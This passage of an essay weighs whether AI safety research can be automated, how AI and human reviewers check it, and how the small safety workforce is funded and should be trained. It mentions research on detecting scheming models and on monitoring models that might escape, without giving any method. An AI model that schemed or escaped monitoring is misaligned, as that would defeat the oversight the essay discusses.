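In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to evaluate the work by thinking about it, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

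Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies should automate that part first, then use a lot of automated labour to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. Agents could run thousands of experiments on debate, how skills generalise, or detecting scheming.

Parts of this plan can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but novices can't, and measuring whether an oversight method helps the novices reach the experts' answers. They also suggest giving agents finished research projects whose results the agents have not seen. Carlsmith's plan would look poor if the methods failed these tests. Even if they passed, people would still have to trust them on questions that no expert can answer, where nobody can check that they work. The disagreement is about how much evidence from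 easier cases could support that trust.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that every field has trouble evaluating AI research, which gives companies commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late if AI progress speeds up sharply.

### Checking is scarce in other sciences too

Other fields report the same shortage. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI. Nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to an interview with Mihai Codreanu, a co-leader of the study, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a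 quarter of it checking AI output, so checking reduced the gain but didn't cancel it. The scientists estimated these figures themselves, and most of the researchers who ran the study work for Google, which sells AI.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, ran into the shortage while trying to automate research in their own fields. They gave groups of AI coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. One reviewer spending two working days on each would need 18 weeks, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take months.

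The two researchers had checked only part of the work and found no major scientific error in that part. For some results, the agents wrote proofs that a computer program could verify, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the paper claims, and the researchers had not yet done this. They also had one company's model review work by another company's model to make the reviews more independent. That may reduce correlated errors, but the two models have probably learned from much of the same text.

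Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar gap in laboratory science. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Results from five drugs are thin evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert, but they do show that someone had to run the tests to learn which suggestions worked. Google DeepMind says that the gap between ideas and validation is widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

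Peltz could find out who was right by testing both sides' ideas on cells. Alignment researchers have comparable tests for many individual failures, but none for the overall claim that a highly capable model will behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm. In other fields, checking is limited mostly by time and equipment, so more reviewers or laboratories would help. In alignment, more reviewers would help less if they all made the same mistakes.

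### Who will do the checking

Machines already do a lot of the checking in alignment research. In the August study, one model read every method's code before it ran, and others audited the trained models' behaviour. Leike says Claude now reads most model transcripts at Anthropic. Machines will probably do almost all checks that have a clear right answer, much as proof-checking programs already verify formal proofs.

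People will probably keep doing the harder checks for longer, such as judging whether a test measures the right thing and what a body of evidence shows. Agents were still poor at designing evaluations in November. But, as with research proposals, nobody knows how good the human judges are either, so a company may choose whichever is cheaper, people or agents. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to write more and more safety assessments, while people evaluate these much as a funding body evaluates research it has paid for.

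Human reviewers are still worth keeping after AI reviewers become better than they are, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws and a person misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of flaws get past both. If the person overlooks every flaw that the AI does, 10% get past both and the person adds nothing. Training agents on human approval tends to make the agents' mistakes more like people's. A company could measure the overlap by hiding known errors in a collection of research, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and counting how many the people miss, how many the agents miss, and how many both miss.

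## Which workforce lessons hold for AI safety

Whether companies use people or agents to check alignment research depends partly on how many people can do the checking and who will pay them. The safety workforce is small, and much of its funding comes from AI companies or from people whose wealth depends on those companies. Six lessons that people draw from earlier automation may help predict what happens to this workforce, though some apply much better than others.

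### The size and funding of the safety workforce

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety is more than a year old. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that in September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Curves fitted to data since 2010 give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the others. If both rates continued, the total would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026.

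McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the number of safety staff at each. Commenters pointed out that this leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't call it that. One said the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 people, while the list gave 10. Another said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for a Cambridge centre worked on relevant topics.

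Company staff are especially hard to count. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) gives a rough count of 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 six months earlier. Most of that difference probably comes from whom each count included, since OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in six months. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a wider definition and estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, according to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*.

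Philanthropists gave the field $110–130 million in 2024, according to another page of that wiki, *Field Building Analysis*. The non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Stan estimates the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies going public. That is more than 300 times the 2024 figure, so safety would presumably receive only a small part of it.

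Anthropic, one of the companies, has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values the company's pledge at $48 billion and says it will go to a public benefit fund, which is not only for safety. If 1% of the pledge went to safety work, that would be $480 million, about four times what philanthropists gave in 2024.

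This money could also shrink quickly. Austin Chen, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that the field's other large donors are heavily invested in AI too. A commenter on the draft relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

### Cheaper research raises demand for researchers

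Nobody sells safety research by the project, so no market shows how much more of it people would buy at a lower price. Companies and philanthropists set budgets, and both salaries and computing come out of them:

safety headcount = safety budget × share spent on people ÷ cost per person

In the earlier example of an agent that took over execution, the share of the budget spent on people fell from 100% to 50%, so a fixed budget paid for half as many researchers. If that shift took three years, the budget would have to grow by 26% a year to keep the same number of people. Safety headcount grew by 21–30% a year until 2025. If budgets kept growing at about that pace, all of the growth would go to computing.

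Some new safety funding pays only for computing. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service, for safety work on models that anyone can download. A professor can use the credits to run more experiments but not to pay an assistant. OpenAI's research staff already run about three workdays of agent work for every human workday.

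Demand for safety work also rises as AI becomes more capable, regardless of what the research costs. A model that only answers questions needs tests for harmful answers, while one that can break into computers also needs secure test environments, monitoring and someone to investigate when it escapes. About 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many did by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Most of that growth came before agents made research much cheaper, so lower costs can't explain it, but more capable models and richer donors can.

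These sources of demand protect jobs less than they seem to. AI companies' stock is likely to be worth most when their agents work well, so donors will have the most to give when agents can do the largest share of the research. Safety headcount could still rise for several years because budgets are growing so fast. But there is no evidence that cheaper research has increased headcount, and a funder who wants more people will have to set money aside for salaries.

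### Work moves towards choosing and checking

With compilers and sequencers, people still chose the problem and interpreted the result. The division of work with agents looks similar so far. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

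People who understood the problem got more out of the agent. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to program. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to get what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as a passed test.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
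|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Part of the gap in verified success may come from the scoring. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and someone who asks for tests is more likely to end up with a passed test on record. The gap is smaller for partial success, which doesn't require that evidence. Nearly all of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so people needed competence more than mastery. That is encouraging for newcomers, but most of the sessions involved software, where a bad choice usually shows up much sooner than it does in choosing a research direction.

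Human choices added less in the August alignment study, where agents did as well with their own ideas as with researchers'. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas, which didn't help either. People still chose the benchmarks, so their role had moved towards checking.

People will also have to decide when agents are fit to do safety research unsupervised. Transformer reports that the alignment researchers it asked knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreed standard of "good enough". Safety research is hard to supervise, so reviewers can't settle the question by counting passed tests, and a company in a hurry could declare its agents ready whenever it liked.

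Work in AI safety is therefore shifting as the earlier tools suggest, though the shift towards checking is clearer than the shift towards choosing. The division of work in the Anthropic figures could still change. Claude was already making about 30% of the planning decisions in the spring of 2026.

### People who do only the automated step lose out

Human computers lost their occupation because arithmetic was all that their employers paid them to do. Few people in AI safety have jobs that narrow, but many newcomers have relied on skill at execution to enter the field. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), Raffel recalls a very successful junior machine learning researcher who had decided that everyone else in the field was smarter, so concentrated on running experiments very quickly and credited that for the success. Raffel says that anyone who can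 prompt a language model now has the same skill. A small Google model wrote, debugged and launched a set of experiments for Raffel in 15 minutes for less than $1, which would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two.

Safety organisations seem to be responding in their hiring. MATS Research, which runs a large training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said hiring was very selective, mainly because there were too few senior people to supervise juniors, and that automation was raising the standard for human contributions. The interviews show what employers look for but don't measure job losses.

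Mathematics is a more extreme case, because proving theorems is both the automated step and the main way to earn a reputation. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic post.

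Brandenberger and colleagues say their survey is not a rigorous scientific study. They sent it out through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It records expectations, and nobody yet knows how many respondents will leave. On the other hand, nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and some may have become more pessimistic since.

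One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on computing for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc, and doubted that the administrator would choose well. The postdoc costs 20 times as much, so the choice depends on what the postdoc contributes besides proofs. Another respondent thought it equally plausible that mathematics would need more people to keep up with AI and that it would lose funding because AI could do most of the work.

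Established specialists did well after the Kinect arrived because they had other projects and were free to switch to them. A safety researcher with a permanent job and several ideas is in a similar position. A newcomer on a six-month contract to run someone else's experiments is closer to a human computer. This lesson applies to AI safety whether or not agents ever learn judgment, because it assumes only that they can execute the research.

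### New tasks absorb the displaced

Automation is already creating work in AI safety, including designing tests for agents, securing the computers they run on and supervising the research they produce. The field is also short of research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, of whom there are only a few dozen worldwide. Nearly half of the AI company vacancies on one leading AI safety job board called for information security skills.

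Most of these jobs suit experienced people better than the juniors whose work agents take over. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists ways into the field for outsiders, and its November additions included a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Some operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any have the experience employers want. A junior who used to run experiments would need several years of other work before filling such a job.

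Mathematicians are having the same discussion. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to turn the profession towards judgment and understanding. They propose that mathematicians explore and explain the mathematics that AI produces, and repair and formalise the existing literature. Agents can already write machine-checkable proofs, so people may not do the formalising for long. Not everyone wants the new work, either. A respondent to the mathematicians' survey felt insulted when professors kept asking them to check AI-generated proofs, because it turned them from a collaborator into a "machine checker".

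Another respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If many mathematicians did the same, they would compete for the few posts that the field's own junior researchers want. The field would gain people who are good at formal reasoning, but not more people to supervise them.

Agents can also do part of the new tasks as soon as they appear. Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while running software rose from 14% to 21% and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. People moved to other kinds of work but kept using the agent. In AI safety, new tasks are likely to absorb experienced people for some years, but there is little reason to expect them to absorb the juniors who lose execution work.

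### Institutions have decades to adapt

Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and programming had grown for decades before agents appeared. Training programmes, universities and funders assumed they would have a similar amount of time to adjust, but expectations in mathematics changed within months.

Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, published by July 2026, explains that universities are slow to react because professors have tenure, training takes decades and hiring is conservative. It says disruption would begin when students looked at their career prospects and fewer enrolled, which might be 5–7 years away. Around the start of August, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and found many of them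 optimistic about their own work. The survey in which 70% of young mathematicians felt less likely to stay began about six weeks later. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that the profession would have to change profoundly in the coming years "and even months".

The August interviews included prominent professors, whereas the survey reached only students and postdocs. The essay may also be right about enrolment, because people who consider leaving often stay. But students decide whether to begin a career based on its prospects, and the prospects they see have changed much faster than any university can change.

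The companies' timetables for automating research are shorter than a doctorate. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. A five-year doctorate started now would end in about 2031. Companies have an interest in sounding confident about such dates, but a student who ignored them would be assuming that they are wrong by at least three years.

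AI safety can adapt faster than mathematics. Most of its training programmes last months and recruit once or twice a year, so they could change what they teach by the next intake. The researchers who run them still need years to develop good judgment. Slow institutions may keep existing staff in their jobs for a long time, but newcomers can't rely on having decades to adapt.

### Juniors learn judgment by doing execution

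In most sciences, students begin with small pieces of other people's projects and develop judgment as they work. If agents do the small pieces, the field may save money now but run short of experienced people later. Tomašev and colleagues raised this worry about future experts.

One respondent to the mathematicians' survey got a first paper because an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do those calculations today, but the respondent learned a lot from them and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Another said that only dead ends gave them the intuition to find their own proofs. A third, who asked AI to explain difficult papers, felt that each struggle they skipped this way made the next one harder.

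Others found that AI helped them learn. It answered questions that would otherwise have waited for a meeting with a supervisor, and it let them work on several projects at once. But one of these mathematicians found it hard to look for a sixth idea after AI had given them five, and missed some obvious observations as a result.

These are individual impressions, and Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the comments without trying to measure who had learned more. A good test would give agents to some newcomers, have others do their experiments by hand, and a year later compare how well each group chose new projects. This would be cheap by the standards of AI research, and a fellowship programme with hundreds of participants could run it.

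The effect of agents on juniors might depend on which part of a project teaches them judgment. Suppose a project takes 10 hours, 8 of them execution, and an agent takes over the execution. A junior who learns mainly by choosing a question and seeing how the answer turns out would get five lessons in the time that one used to take. A junior who learns mainly by finding out why the code gave a strange answer would get fewer lessons, because the agent would fix the problem first. Both kinds of learning probably matter in safety research, where people have to notice when a result is too good to be true.

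Agents also make it harder for senior people to tell who has learned anything. Raffel gets paper drafts from prospective students for which a language model, prompted by the student, probably conceived the project, did the work and wrote the text. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest hiring on talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers. A safety fellowship could ask applicants to defend a project for half an hour, including the parts an agent did.

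Juniors have traditionally developed judgment by doing the execution by hand. This clearly worked, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Until someone tests this, programmes should keep some of the practice, because it takes few resources and a generation of researchers who can't check an agent's work would be hard to replace.

### Whether to back senior researchers or train more juniors

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), alignment researcher David Demitri Africa argues that because the cost of execution is falling, the field should stop funding people to implement experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good taste and in tools for them. Africa bases this advice on a division of alignment research into four kinds of work.

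| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | Agents improve steadily, and the best researchers in each field become much more productive |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles people's speed, with no larger change within 18 months |
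| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa recommends that funders pay for open-ended technical work and formalisation, but not for carrying out work that is already specified, and that research teams like Africa's own concentrate on formalisation and strategy. Three of the five research programmes Africa considered had not yet found precise questions to work on, so more programmers would not have helped them.

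The forecast for specified execution looks roughly right so far, since agents in the August study coded, trained and tested methods with almost no help. But people still stepped in at least once in over half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, so "nearly all" may be premature. Africa's forecast for mathematics now looks wrong. In March, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Africa tentatively expected automation of mathematical work to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6–12 months. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98%. Formalising a vague worry is different from solving a stated problem, but the error is a reason to put little weight on 18-month forecasts.

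Africa admits that the evidence on formalisation is thin and holds the advice to hire many people with good taste "at low confidence". Better ways of checking alignment claims could speed up the automation of formalisation, and machines might be able to search for taste.

#### The case for training people now

The field has reason to keep training newcomers because agents need direction. In Anthropic's data, even an intermediate understanding of the problem roughly doubled the rate of verified success. If competence gives most of the benefit, training many competent supervisors could be cheaper than finding a few brilliant ones.

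Judgment also takes years to acquire, so a decision to stop training people is slow to reverse. A hypothetical field has 200 senior researchers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and newcomers take four years to become senior. If funders stop training people in 2027, those already in training will replace the leavers until 2031. If funders find in 2031 that agents still can't judge research and resume training, the first new seniors will arrive in 2035. By then the field will have about 130 senior researchers.

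The third reason is insurance. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith argues for automating safety research on the grounds that it may need a great deal of labour quickly, while many AI systems are advancing capabilities, and that people are slow and few. But if companies can't trust agents to do this research, the field will have only the people it has already trained.

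How much that insurance is worth depends on how soon agents acquire judgment. Let p be the chance that they match experienced people before a trainee becomes useful, V the value of the trainee's work if they don't, and C the cost of the training, including whatever else the money could have done. Training is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × V > C

If p is 20%, the trainee's work has to be worth 1.25 times its cost. At 60%, Clark's figure for AI building its own successor by the end of 2028, it has to be worth 2.5 times its cost, and at 90%, ten times. Fast automation therefore weakens the case for training but doesn't eliminate it, especially since trained people would be most valuable if other funders had stopped training them.

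The strongest objection is that the field already trains more people than it can employ. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026. At McAleese's growth rates, the field added about 280 jobs a year, or one for every seven to nine graduates. A graduate's real odds of finding a job are better, because some fellows take more than one programme, people leaving jobs create openings, and the count misses many employers. But employers told MATS Research that they were short of senior people to supervise juniors, and another hundred fellowships would make that shortage worse.

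The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Under either one, paying a junior to run experiments that an agent could run wastes money. Paying a senior researcher to spend a day a week with two juniors, who choose small projects, direct agents through them and then defend the results, supports the senior's judgment and helps the juniors develop their own. Funders could therefore fund apprenticeships without paying people to run experiments that agents could run.

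#### What funders and newcomers might do

In the table, "slow" means that in ten years agents are still worse than experienced people at choosing and judging research, and "fast" means that they catch up in about three years.

| Lesson | Funder, slow | Funder, fast | Newcomer, slow | Newcomer, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper research raises demand | Let salaries grow along with computing | Reserve money for human reviewers outside the companies | Expect more openings, but ask how long the funding lasts | Don't count on more openings |
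| Work moves to choosing and checking | Pay for senior time and the design of tests | Pay people to measure which errors agents and human reviewers both miss | Practise choosing problems and defending the choice | Learn to check one kind of work very well |
| People with only the automated step lose out | Stop funding posts that consist of execution | The same | Don't specialise in running experiments | The same |
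| New tasks absorb the displaced | Pay for routes into security and research management | Pay for short placements | Add a scarce skill to research | Choose skills that take months to learn |
| Institutions have decades | Multi-year fellowships are reasonable | Review grants every year | A doctorate is still reasonable | Start a doctorate only if it would be worth having anyway |
| Juniors learn by doing | Pay mentors to set some work without agents | Train a few people as insurance | Do some early projects by hand | Do by hand what you will need to check |

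Only the advice about execution is the same in both cases, so it is the safest to act on now. Where the advice differs, a funder can hedge by supporting both long and short fellowships and shifting money between them as tests of agents' judgment improve. If half of the trainees turn out to be unnecessary, the funder loses part of its budget.

A newcomer has only one career and can't spread risk the way a funder can. Someone who spends five years becoming a specialist in a field agents then take over has lost those years. A newcomer should therefore give fast automation more weight than a funder with the same beliefs would, and prefer skills that other employers also want, such as security or statistics.

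Newcomers can also learn from the projects that senior researchers choose to propose. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collects the projects offered by four fellowships and describes each as a bet by the people who proposed it. An applicant could ask a prospective mentor which parts of a project an agent would do and what the mentor would expect a person to learn from it.
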